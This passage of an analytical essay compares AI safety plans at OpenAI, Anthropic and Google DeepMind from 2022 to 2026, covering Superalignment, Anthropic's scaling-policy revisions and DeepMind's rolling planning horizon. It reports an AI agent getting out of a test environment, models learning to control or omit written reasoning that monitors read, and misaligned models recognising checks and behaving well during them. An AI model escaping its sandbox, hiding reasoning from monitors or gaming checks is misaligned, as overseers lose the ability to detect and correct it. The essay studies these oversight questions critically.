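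Altman has since defended changing course more generally. The Decoder quotes him as saying that some people want a leader who is certain and never changes, but that things in AI "change extremely quickly". Mintzberg's account of emergent strategy allows for such changes, but an organisation that changes its strategy because it has learned something should be able to say what it learned. Altman also told *The New Yorker* that his "vibes" did not match much traditional AI safety work, and that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", which Tech Brew calls vague.

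### Learning from deployment

In early March 2025, OpenAI published *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principles. OpenAI said it treats safety as a science and learns from "iterative deployment", releasing models gradually and studying what happens. It did not assume it could predict every alignment problem from theory. It also said it would combine several safeguards in case one failed, and look for methods that become more effective as models become more capable.

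This is close to Lindblom's branch method. It suits problems that show up in use while they are still small, and OpenAI's customers had already noticed problems that its benchmarks missed. It is much less suited to hidden problems. OpenAI had warned in 2022 that an abrupt change in the technology could make the lessons from current models useless, and a company that relies mainly on gradual deployment is betting that no such change will come.

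OpenAI kept the aim of supervising systems more capable than people. Reece (2025), a software developer who quoted that passage on his blog, said his biggest concern was probably AI agents working without human supervision. The principles set no date or budget for the work. An outsider could criticise them but would have struggled to show that OpenAI had broken one.

### An automated researcher by March 2028

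OpenAI returned to dated goals in 2026. In *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Constantin (2026) reports in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that the company counted 3.1 workdays by AI agents for each workday by a person.

People were still heavily involved. A person stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Fortune (2026), and researchers delegated very little high-level planning. OpenAI said people still set its research priorities and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems".

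By 2026 OpenAI's goal had changed from the automated alignment researcher it wanted in 2023 to an automated AI researcher. The new system would work on making models more capable as well as on making them safe. The critics of 2022 had doubted that anyone could build an automated alignment researcher without also building an automated AI researcher, and OpenAI may have come to agree with them. Separately, researchers have begun to test whether AI systems are any good at alignment research.

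### Pachocki's warning

On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind* (2026), a much more worried account of where this was going. He strongly expected that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development, and he thought nobody was prepared for the consequences.

He called monitoring models' written reasoning OpenAI's primary bet for checking whether its alignment methods work. If developers reward a model only for its results and never for its written reasoning, training gives it no direct reason to keep bad intentions out of that reasoning, and a monitor can look for them there. OpenAI hid its first reasoning model's written reasoning from users mainly to avoid pressure to make it look nice.

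This method does not appear in either the 2022 plan or the Superalignment announcement. According to Pachocki, OpenAI saw its potential while developing reasoning models, and the first convincing results with those models came in mid-2023, around the time of the announcement. Measured against the published plans, the company's most important safety check was therefore an emergent strategy, which grew out of work to make models more capable. The Superalignment announcement had left room for it, since OpenAI expected to add entirely new areas of research.

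Pachocki then gave three reasons why the bet was weakening. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise. They are also getting better at controlling their reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. He hoped researchers could fix some of this, perhaps by training monitors that also look at a model's internal activity, but he expected confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. Yudkowsky and Soares had wanted companies to name the assumption they rely on and say so when it starts to fail, much as Pachocki did here.

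He wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but did not say when that would be necessary. He also wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and he wanted governments or auditors to enforce shared safety standards.

In the same essay he explained that OpenAI was concentrating its research on self-improvement because it believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, praises the warning but points out that OpenAI was not steering away from what it warned about, which he blames on competitive pressure. Pachocki's answer is that no company can fix this alone. That is plausible, but it leaves unclear how much competition OpenAI would tolerate before holding back on its own.

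### Limits without numbers

OpenAI addressed when to stop in *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman signed on November 30, 2026. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that made humanity lose control of its future. The first principle they proposed is that AI companies should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and loosen them as safety methods improve. The second is that a company should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold of capability.

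Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Companies could compare their scores if they all used the same text. But perplexity doesn't measure whether safeguards work. They apparently saw this, since they wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

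Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if a company did not. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls OpenAI's post a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits".

His reading is too dismissive. Altman and Brockman also disclosed that OpenAI had temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, after an AI agent got out of a test environment, and said that this had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. But OpenAI described the pause as a response to an accident, and a reader of the November post still could not predict what would make it stop again.

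### What OpenAI kept and what it dropped

The table sets the six documents side by side.

| Document | Goal | Method | Resources | Deadline | Stopping condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, August 2022 | An AI system that helps solve the other alignment problems | Human feedback, AI-assisted evaluation, automated alignment research | None stated | None | None |
| Superalignment, July 2023 | Solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence | Build, check and stress-test an automated alignment researcher | 20% of computing power secured by July 2023 | July 2027 | None |
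| Safety statement, March 2025 | Safe AGI under human control | Gradual deployment and several layers of safeguards | None stated | None | None specified |
| Research acceleration, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | Give agents a growing share of research | No share stated for alignment | March 2028 | People decide whether to pause |
| Pachocki's essay, September 2026 | Aligned AI, with people still part of its development | Alignment training, monitoring, automated research | "Heavily" invested, no figure | None | Withhold scaling "as needed" |
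| Statement, November 2026 | People stay in control | Shared limits that loosen as safety improves | None stated | None | Safeguards before each threshold, but no threshold set |

Since 2022, OpenAI has kept its plan to have AI systems do much of the alignment work, despite criticism, and has continued to learn from each model in turn. It had no stopping conditions in 2022 and has since promised some, but without specifying the important numbers.

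The computing pledge and the standard of convincing the machine learning and safety community both disappeared. The closest thing to an explanation for the pledge's disappearance is what Murati reportedly told Leike in private. OpenAI now promises in its statement of principles to be transparent about "when, how, and why" its operating principles change. A similar promise about its research plans would have required it to explain what happened to Superalignment.

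In 2023, OpenAI set itself a four-year deadline to solve alignment, ending in July 2027, and planned to have an automated researcher early enough to help. It now gives March 2028 as the date for an automated researcher, eight months after that deadline, and no longer gives a date for solving alignment.

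## Publishing commitments and goals: Anthropic, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI attached no penalty to breaking its computing pledge. In 2023, Anthropic made a stricter commitment, promising to stop training more capable models if they became dangerous before its safeguards were ready. Stopping would cost the company money and let its rivals get ahead, so everyone who worked there had a reason to finish the safeguards.

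Anthropic had started with a looser document, "Core Views on AI Safety" (March 2023), in which it said it did not know how hard alignment would be. If the problem was easy, existing techniques such as training from human feedback might be nearly enough. If it was of intermediate difficulty, people could solve it with a great deal of scientific work. If it was very hard, nobody would find a way to make a highly capable system safe, and Anthropic could help most by collecting evidence of this and warning people.

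Anthropic spread its research across these possibilities. Better training methods would help most if the problem was easy or intermediate. Interpretability and tests for hidden bad behaviour would help at intermediate difficulty, and might also show that the problem was harder than that. The Manhattan Project also pursued several methods in case any one failed, but Anthropic was hedging against not knowing how hard the problem was as well. The Core Views set no deadlines and gave no test for deciding that alignment was very hard, so readers could hardly tell if Anthropic departed from them.

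### Promising to stop

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), released on September 19, 2023, was much easier to break. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Its models at the time were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if, for example, it could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, and Anthropic would then need stronger defences against misuse and theft.

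In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could build a more dangerous model before it could meet the requirements for that model's safety level. It had not yet worked out the requirements for ASL-4, but promised to do so by the time it reached ASL-3.

In October 2024 Anthropic reported four ways it had not followed the letter of the policy. Two were the late round of tests and the missing techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It had also replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy with ones it thought better, without updating the policy. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the promised safety margin, a sixfold increase in scale, because it could not predict that margin with confidence.

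Most of this looks like sensible people finding that they had written their rules too early. The tests were late because the team was improving them, and Anthropic responded by allowing six months between rounds instead of three. But a sceptic would point out that when the rules conflicted with the company's judgment, the company followed its judgment and then changed the rules. The lapses are known only because Anthropic disclosed them.

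Days before activating its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might also have abandoned its early promise about ASL-4. Anthropic had not highlighted that change on its page of past versions, although a marked-up copy linked there discussed it.

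### What the promises did inside the company

In February 2026, when Anthropic replaced the policy, Holden Karnofsky gave the most detailed account of how these promises had worked. He is not a neutral source. In 2023 he helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, develop the idea of such policies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its own policy, began pushing for a rewrite the next month, and went on to lead it. He is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He wrote that the views in his account were his own, not the company's.

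Karnofsky's best example of a forcing function is the effort to stop people from using Anthropic's models to make chemical or biological weapons. Researchers built classifiers, smaller models that scan users' questions and the main model's answers. He thinks they gave this work priority largely because of the policy. Engineers also had to fit the classifiers into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the classifiers had blocked, decide who should get an exemption, and make sure other companies selling access to the models ran the same checks.

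These people worked in different departments and had other priorities. Karnofsky thinks that without the policy, only some of them would have cared about jailbreaks, and the defences would have been weak because so many things had to go right. Because of the policy, anyone who held up the work was endangering a public goal that the company's leaders supported. An official responsible for the policy met regularly with the departments to coordinate the work. Anthropic also had to publish a report on the finished safeguards, and staff who later wanted to loosen a safeguard would point out that the next update would have to explain why.

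Karnofsky is fairly sure that Anthropic would not have achieved such strong defences without something like the policy, but much less sure that they were worth the effort. Nobody can check what the company would have done otherwise, and the defences also had a large gap. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that for 11 months the classifiers did not cover contractors' conversations with the models. A public goal can therefore coordinate the departments that somebody has thought to include, but it may not reveal that one is missing.

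The results for security were mixed. The policy led Anthropic to work much harder on protecting its models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy to run a model. One measure limited how fast data could leave its systems. At a gigabyte per second, a thief could copy a terabyte in about 17 minutes, but at a megabyte per second it would take more than 11 days, which gives the company time to notice. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but he worries that it drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks.

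Staff also disagreed about what the security goal required. Some thought that even a skilled employee with permission to use the weights should be unable to steal them, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others thought the goal didn't cover such employees, and he thinks Anthropic would probably have met that standard without the limits on data. Anthropic settled the question in May 2025 by amending the footnote to adopt the easier reading.

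Karnofsky thought the distant requirements did the most harm. People at Anthropic generally took the policy to mean that the next levels would require protection against hackers working for governments. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such defences in that time without pausing AI development, possibly for years, or slowing it nearly as much. Staff could either try projects that were unlikely to succeed or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirements did not take effect.

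This affected how Anthropic judged the models. It would have to stop or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, but could carry on if it found that the model fell just short. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to reach the convenient answer, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

There is some independent support for this. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the policy's first threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". An honest person under pressure can make a subjective judgment badly without noticing, so Karnofsky's assurance that the calls were reasonable is weaker evidence than his description of the pressure.

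He concluded that a published goal should be ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial, meaning the company will still be glad it pursued the goal even if circumstances change. He compared this to running a 5K, where someone trying to beat their own best time will run faster than someone trying to break the world record. The jailbreak goal met these criteria, apart from his doubts about its value, but the requirements for the next levels were far from achievable.

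This is good advice for motivating people. But the old requirements were based on what would make the risk low, and a company that starts with what it can achieve may never work that out. If an adequate safeguard would take five years and the dangerous model is two years away, a company following Karnofsky's rule would choose a smaller goal, but it would still need another way to decide whether to build the model.

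### Version 3.0

Karnofsky thought Anthropic was trying to use its old policy as a standard for making AI safe, a way of assessing risk in public and a forcing function, all at once. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic separated these three roles in version 3.0 of the policy.

The standard became a set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and its successors present alongside a more modest list of what the company plans to do by itself. For example, security strong enough to resist most government-backed thieves moved from the company's commitments to the recommendations. Anthropic moved its public assessment of risk to risk reports and began using the roadmap to push itself to act. GovAI notes that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and also promised to match a competitor's better ones if it could do so at a similar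 cost.

Anthropic's biggest change was to drop its implied promise to pause even if its competitors did not. It argued that if only careful developers stop, careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will no longer be able to do useful safety research. Karnofsky added that a company will probably lose the ability to show that its models are safe long before it can convince anyone else that they are dangerous. Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thought that a company that stopped work during such a period would look deluded and help its rivals raise money.

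The argument assumes that a developer can tell when it is more careful than its rivals, and most developers probably think they are. It also gives every developer a reason to continue as long as any other does. Chris Painter of METR worried that without a threshold that sets off an alarm, danger could rise so gradually that there is never an obvious moment to stop.

GovAI's reviewers were rather negative at first, mainly because they thought dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the roadmap and the risk reports, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They still objected that Anthropic sets its own goals and grades itself on them, and suggested that it could at least promise minimum staffing or funding for the roadmap. They also thought that if the problem was a lack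 of collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

Anthropic later did some of this. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 the company was calling for a pause on condition that several leading developers in several countries "agree to stop under the same conditions". In October, Anthropic set itself a deadline of January 15, 2027 to publish a proposal for how governments could control the pace of AI development, or explain why it had decided not to.

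### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from government-backed hackers. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable, that Anthropic should never have published it, and that the company was right to abandon it. But he thinks people should hold a company to account for breaking a promise even when breaking it is right.

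Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies catastrophic risks at Cambridge, added that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary policies when governments were more willing to regulate. If he is right, Anthropic had already benefited from making the commitments.

In its defence, Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and each version contained an exception. The 2023 exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Version 2.0 had a broader one that let Anthropic lower its requirements if another developer was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided Anthropic acknowledged the danger and pressed the US government to act. Version 3.0 makes the lower requirements the default rather than an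 exception, and Anthropic adopts stronger ones if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a critic in 2023 that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". He now says he meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. His colleague Drake Thomas thinks version 3.0 is an improvement, but he also thinks much of the original text and many employees' statements, including some of his own, presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they were. He says this showed poor judgment and deserves criticism.

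Karnofsky was surprised at how few people could say exactly who had promised them what. He wants readers to ask whether a change is good rather than assume that loosening a commitment is bad in itself. He adds that the rewrite took about a year, so Anthropic could hardly change the policy at will.

Mowshowitz answers that people's anger at broken commitments was what enforced them. This is a problem for Karnofsky, whose forcing functions rely on embarrassment. A company that can lower a goal without embarrassment has little reason to struggle to meet it. Karnofsky does want some friction in changing commitments, though less than he met. Nobody knows how much is enough, and someone who has just pushed through a change may not be the best judge.

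The written policy promised a pause but also let Anthropic withdraw that promise. Anthropic let people believe in the promise and benefited from this, so it seems fair to say it broke its promise. Announcing the change openly, before the promise required a pause, was still much better than quietly failing to keep it. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for that, but he now reads its remaining commitments as statements of intent.

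Anthropic has continued to revise the policy. It issued four versions in the first 20 months and then five in less than five.

| Version | In force from | Notable content |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Safety levels, and a promise to pause if safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Six months between tests instead of three, and a broader exception |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Two separate thresholds for automated AI research |
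| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Sophisticated insiders left out of the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Industry recommendations, risk reports and a roadmap; no implied promise to pause alone |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | A clearer threshold for automated research, and a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside review of risk reports |
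| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | A revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | The threshold for automated research that Anthropic applied in November |

### The roadmap's record

Anthropic's first roadmap, from February 2026, had eight goals. Its log and its archive of former goals show what had happened to those eight by October 19.

| Goal | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
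| Report on how long to keep customers' data | April 1, 2026 | Finished March 29 |
| Start one to three "moonshot" security projects | April 1, 2026 | Recorded as complete April 2, then replaced by goals for two projects |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | Recorded as complete July 8 |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | October 1, 2026 | Retired October 19, with part of it unfinished |
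| Find jailbreaks better than the bug bounty does | January 1, 2027 | Finished October 6, 2026 |
| Investigate cyber attacks automatically | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Monitor all critical AI development inside the company | January 1, 2027 | Open |
| Improve security across the company | July 1, 2027 | Open, with two areas added |

Anthropic therefore counts four goals as complete and one as retired, and the three open ones are not yet due. This is a respectable record, but three of the four completed goals required only writing a report, choosing some projects or publishing proposals. The jailbreak goal was harder, and Anthropic had only moderate confidence of meeting it. It finished almost three months early with a system that did in a day or two what took the bounty's participants weeks or months.

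The security projects show why a goal that looks doubtful can be worth keeping. When Anthropic postponed part of this work in May, it was sceptical that isolating its networks would be feasible within a year or two. It continued the study anyway, and by October it planned to run some systems in isolated environments in the near future. It judged that it had "broadly achieved" the goals for both projects, though it had prioritised other work over the physical security controls originally described.

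The retired goal was the only one about alignment. Claude's Constitution describes the character and principles Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. In February the company said it would keep the public version up to date, check a representative sample of its training data and rewards for serious conflicts with the constitution, and assess how its models behaved, using interpretability as well as ordinary tests. It would also "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that the models were aligned, meaning it would try hard to disprove them. One likely method was to train a model to misbehave and see whether the assessment detected this.

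In July Anthropic changed the deadline for updating the public Constitution. It had promised to publish within 90 days of a relevant internal update, but now the 90 days would start when it began using a model trained on the new text. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the change also gave the company more time, since training a model on a new version could take months.

Anthropic reported the results on October 19, which was 18 days after the target date. It had kept the Constitution up to date, and interpretability had become an important part of its assessments. It had tested its arguments on deliberately misaligned models, but "not as extensively as we had intended". It had stopped checking the training data routinely because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. A later check of another sample found nothing either. The data may have been fine, or the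 new check, which looked for conflicts that Claude itself could detect, may have missed the same problems as the old reviews.

Anthropic lists the goal as retired, although it says it missed part of it. It is still considering which goals would work best for alignment, and for now promises only to keep updating the public Constitution. Perhaps the goal was a bad one. If so, Anthropic was sensible to drop it, and explaining why was better than OpenAI's silence about Superalignment. But Anthropic was left with target dates for its goals on security, misuse, monitoring and policy, and no goal devoted to alignment. Karnofsky's rule may lead companies to set goals this way, because it is much easier to say what would be achievable for a jailbreak finder than for alignment.

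### A threshold met in a securities filing

By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which required it to file a description of its risks for investors. On November 10, in the second amendment to that filing, it said that it had met the policy's threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

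Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to meet this threshold. The first is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, so that models improve as much in one year as they otherwise would have in two. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in an ordinary year, the combined gain is 9-fold. At double the pace, it would be 81-fold (9 × 9). The second way also requires that automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and that the trend seems likely to produce even greater acceleration if it continues.

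Anthropic can meet the second condition by observing a doubling or by expecting one, and in November it relied on expectation. It based the decision on future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Counting expectations makes sense because test scores reflect research from months earlier, and a company that waits for them may act too late. Anthropic had admitted in the filing's first amendment, on November 2, that it had once noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by July. But Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, so readers could not judge the forecast.

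The declaration required Anthropic to do little that it was not already doing. At this threshold it had promised to complete its moonshot security projects, to beat its bug bounty at finding jailbreaks, to monitor its internal AI development, to assess its models' alignment systematically, and to report on all of this, subject to outside review. It had already said the first two were complete. The monitoring was not due until January, and the alignment assessments had been part of the goal it retired three weeks earlier.

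Anthropic's promise to delay development applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Such evidence would be hard to find while OpenAI is openly trying to automate its own research.

Meeting the threshold would have had much greater consequences under the old policy. GovAI notes that version 3.0 kept the definition of the higher of the old policy's two thresholds for automated research. Karnofsky had thought that crossing that higher threshold would require a pause or slowdown. Anthropic dropped the requirement less than nine months before it declared the threshold met.

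That timing supports the critics' view that the promise disappeared shortly before it would have mattered. It also supports Karnofsky's view that a severe penalty discourages honest assessment, because Anthropic might not have made the same declaration if doing so had required it to stop work just before a share sale. The filing can't show which view is right. A company that hides important risks from investors can be sued, so Anthropic had a reason to disclose the acceleration whatever its safety policy required.

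Anthropic also wanted research to accelerate. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the company's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and notes its claim that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. According to Yang Liang (2026), on the Chinese news site DoNews, Anthropic also told investors that it had no plan to let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight, and that it was considering changing the policy to preserve human control.

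Anthropic went ahead with the share sale, and on November 17 its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or about $61 billion at the middle of that range. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy. It also relays criticism from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build self-improving AI.

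Anthropic's pause in general releases, which became public on November 30, was not part of its plans for this threshold, although since version 3.1 it had stated explicitly that it was free to pause whenever it saw fit. In April Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic made an important sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. By early December the pause had lasted only a few days.

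## Planning a few years ahead: Google DeepMind's approach

Karnofsky thought Anthropic's old policy did the most harm where it set requirements for models the company might not build for years. Google DeepMind deliberately plans less far ahead, using a rolling horizon. It plans in detail for a limited period and renews the plan as that period moves forward.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which DeepMind published in April 2025, explains why the company thinks planning a few years ahead can work. DeepMind sees nothing fundamental that would stop AI at human ability. It finds it plausible that powerful systems will arrive by 2030, and that AI systems will speed up the research that produces better AI systems. The short planning horizon also depends on an assumption of continuity, which is that general capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing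 power and research effort grow gradually.

Progress can be continuous in this sense and still be very fast. Suppose a model's score on a test of general ability rises by one point each time research effort doubles. If effort doubles once a year, the score rises one point a year. If AI researchers then make effort double every month, the score rises 12 points a year, but developers can still test a model after each one-point gain. The assumption would fail if a single doubling added 12 points.

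If the assumption holds, DeepMind can test its methods as models improve and find mistakes that only appear in more capable models. It also doesn't need methods that would work on an arbitrarily capable system. The paper covers AI that performs at least as well as 99 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves "novel risks from superintelligence" for later.

Because powerful systems might arrive soon, DeepMind wants safeguards it could put in place quickly at any time. It therefore concentrates on methods that fit the way developers already train and run models. Other approaches might give stronger theoretical guarantees, but DeepMind is not sure they will be ready in time. The quicker methods are more ad hoc and could stop fitting if developers changed how they build models.

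The company also has to prepare for dangers before it has clear evidence of them, a problem it calls the "evidence dilemma". Unlike a carmaker, which can recall its cars after the first few brakes fail, a developer can't wait for a model to cause a catastrophe before deciding how to prevent one. DeepMind compromises by starting work on some dangers before they look likely. It does this only when it can foresee how a model would acquire the necessary abilities, so the approach leaves out any danger that nobody can yet describe.

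### How the horizon moves

Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, described the method in an interview that Rob Wiblin recorded for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours on December 4, 2025. Shah was giving his own views, not Google's. His team makes rough forecasts of what could go wrong over the next three months to five years, depending on the subject, then checks whether DeepMind is ready for those problems. If not, DeepMind might slow down, pause development or talk to governments. For example, Shah's median guess was that monitoring models' written reasoning would stay useful for about four years, and the team was already thinking about what to do after that.

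Shah thought it would be "sheer hubris" to claim to have found every problem that superintelligence might raise, let alone to have solved them all. His example comes from anthropics, the study of what observers should conclude from the fact that they exist and are who they are. On some views, an AI system and a person with the same evidence should reach different conclusions because they are different observers. People might then have reason not to hand such questions over even to a perfectly aligned AI system. Shah thinks this could matter before superintelligence arrives, but he would rather deal with it when it comes up.

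Detailed plans also go out of date. Two or three years before the interview, many researchers wanted to add writing about alignment to training data so that models could help more with alignment research. By late 2025, Shah said, opinion had roughly reversed. Researchers now worried that a model might adopt the character of a malicious AI from such writing, or learn the details of the safeguards it would face. A developer that had promised to add the writing would have been committed to a method it now thought harmful.

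This is a good argument against promising to use a particular method, but a weaker one against promising a result. A developer could promise to show that its monitoring works before relying on it, and still be free to choose the monitor. Shah's other objection applies to both kinds of promise. He thinks a company that wants to get out of a commitment will do so, and he cited Anthropic's softening of its policy, even before version 3.0.

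The last step of his method is the weakest, partly because Shah's team can only advise. If the team thinks something is wrong, he tells his manager, who can recommend against a launch, but Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, makes the final decision. Shah thinks a safety team does better by giving decision-makers good information than by treating them as adversaries, and he may be right. But he did not say how unready DeepMind would have to be before slowing down, so outsiders could not tell if it had skipped this step.

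Readiness also depends on how fast research is moving. In an invented example, DeepMind expects a dangerous capability in 24 months and needs 15 months to build a safeguard. If AI research then doubles in speed, the capability arrives in 12 months and the safeguard is 3 months late. Shah argues that AI systems could also speed up safety research, because it is so similar to other AI research, as long as the company devotes computing power to it. If safety research also doubled in speed, the safeguard would take seven and a half months and be ready in time. But he is much less confident that governance would speed up, so a developer that turned to governments because it was unready might find them even less prepared.

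### The argument about roadmaps

Shah was the other party to the 2026 online argument about whether programmes like Apollo had an early roadmap. The argument began when he objected to the common claim that every company's safety plan is to have AI systems do its alignment work. He compared using AI for research to hiring people more competent than he is. Hiring has risks, such as taking on someone whose work looks good only because the manager judges it badly, but he thought it would be very misleading to call hiring his safety plan.

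The critic asked Shah whether he had a plan for misaligned superintelligence. Shah answered that it made no sense to have a "plan" in the sense AI safety researchers usually mean. If he personally had one, it was to forecast capabilities and risks some way ahead, work out how to address them, and repeat. The critic called this extremely vague and said large, complex, important projects should have a roadmap that people can check for consistency. Shah said this matched his experience of research projects of up to about ten person-years, but not of larger ones.

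The critic then offered the bet, in which even a list of problems and possible solutions counted as a roadmap. Shah replied that DeepMind's 2025 paper already met that standard.

Part of this dispute was about the word "roadmap". The Manhattan Project and Apollo did have roadmaps in the critic's sense, so by that definition Shah was wrong about at least those two large projects. But the definition is loose enough to cover DeepMind's paper too. The critic actually wanted a route all the way to superintelligence, which the paper doesn't try to give.

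They also disagreed about two factual points that no existing experiment would settle. The critic thought DeepMind's two lines of defence could not cope with superintelligence. Shah thought they might, though he expected to be surprised. He also argued that the methods need to carry over from models that cannot take control to models that can, which is a much smaller step than going from today's models to superintelligence. If he is right, a developer could get from today's models to superintelligence with a series of short plans.

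In a separate discussion, another critic asked only for DeepMind to say how likely amplified oversight was to fail, what DeepMind would do if it did, and whether it would by then be too late to pause. Shah replied that people outside AI safety don't expect this of a plan. He guessed that the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, had no long section on what would happen if the United Nations became deadlocked. The critic checked and confirmed this, but said a deadlock would obviously have led back to an arms race. The critic had little idea what would happen if DeepMind's approach failed. Shah agreed that the paper was an approach and said he almost never calls it a plan.

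The second critic has the stronger argument. DeepMind can say what it would do if a method named in its paper failed within five years, even if it declines to plan for problems nobody has imagined.

### Playbooks and bumpers

Karnofsky had defended acting without a full plan in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. In *A playbook for AI risk reduction* he argued that people need a plan when they are almost certain to fail unless several things go right, as when they start a company. He didn't think AI was like that, because he saw some chance of avoiding disaster even if safety efforts barely grew. He preferred a playbook, a set of measures that each help even if people neglect the others. He proposed alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI projects, and information security. People could try all four and do more of whatever worked.

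A playbook suits a developer less well than it suits a whole field, where nobody is in charge and people can choose the work they are best at. A developer has to decide whether to build the next model, and four helpful measures may still not be enough to make building it safe.

Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, proposed something more specific in *Putting Up Bumpers* (2025). Bumpers in a bowling alley keep a child's ball out of the gutter. Similarly, a developer that can't be sure of training an aligned model can set up many largely independent ways of catching a misaligned one, such as examining its internal workings, trying to provoke bad behaviour and watching it closely in early use. If any of these reveals a problem, the developer goes back to an earlier stage of training, changes something and tries again.

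The bumpers give a developer a definite reason to stop, which a playbook does not, but how well they work depends heavily on how independent they are. Suppose a developer has three checks that each catch 80 per cent of misaligned models. If the checks are independent, only 0.8 per cent of misaligned models will get past all three (0.2³). But if 10 per cent of misaligned models can recognise any check and behave well during it, about 10 per cent will get past all three, even though each check may still catch 80 per cent overall. Each time the developer retrains after an alarm, it again risks producing a model that can recognise the checks.

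### Mistakes that nobody notices

All these methods assume that a developer will notice its mistakes and survive them. John Wentworth, who also criticised OpenAI's 2022 plan, questioned this assumption in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). He expects things to turn out fine anyway where people can build something, notice what goes wrong and fix it, so he thinks safety researchers should concentrate on the cases where they can't.

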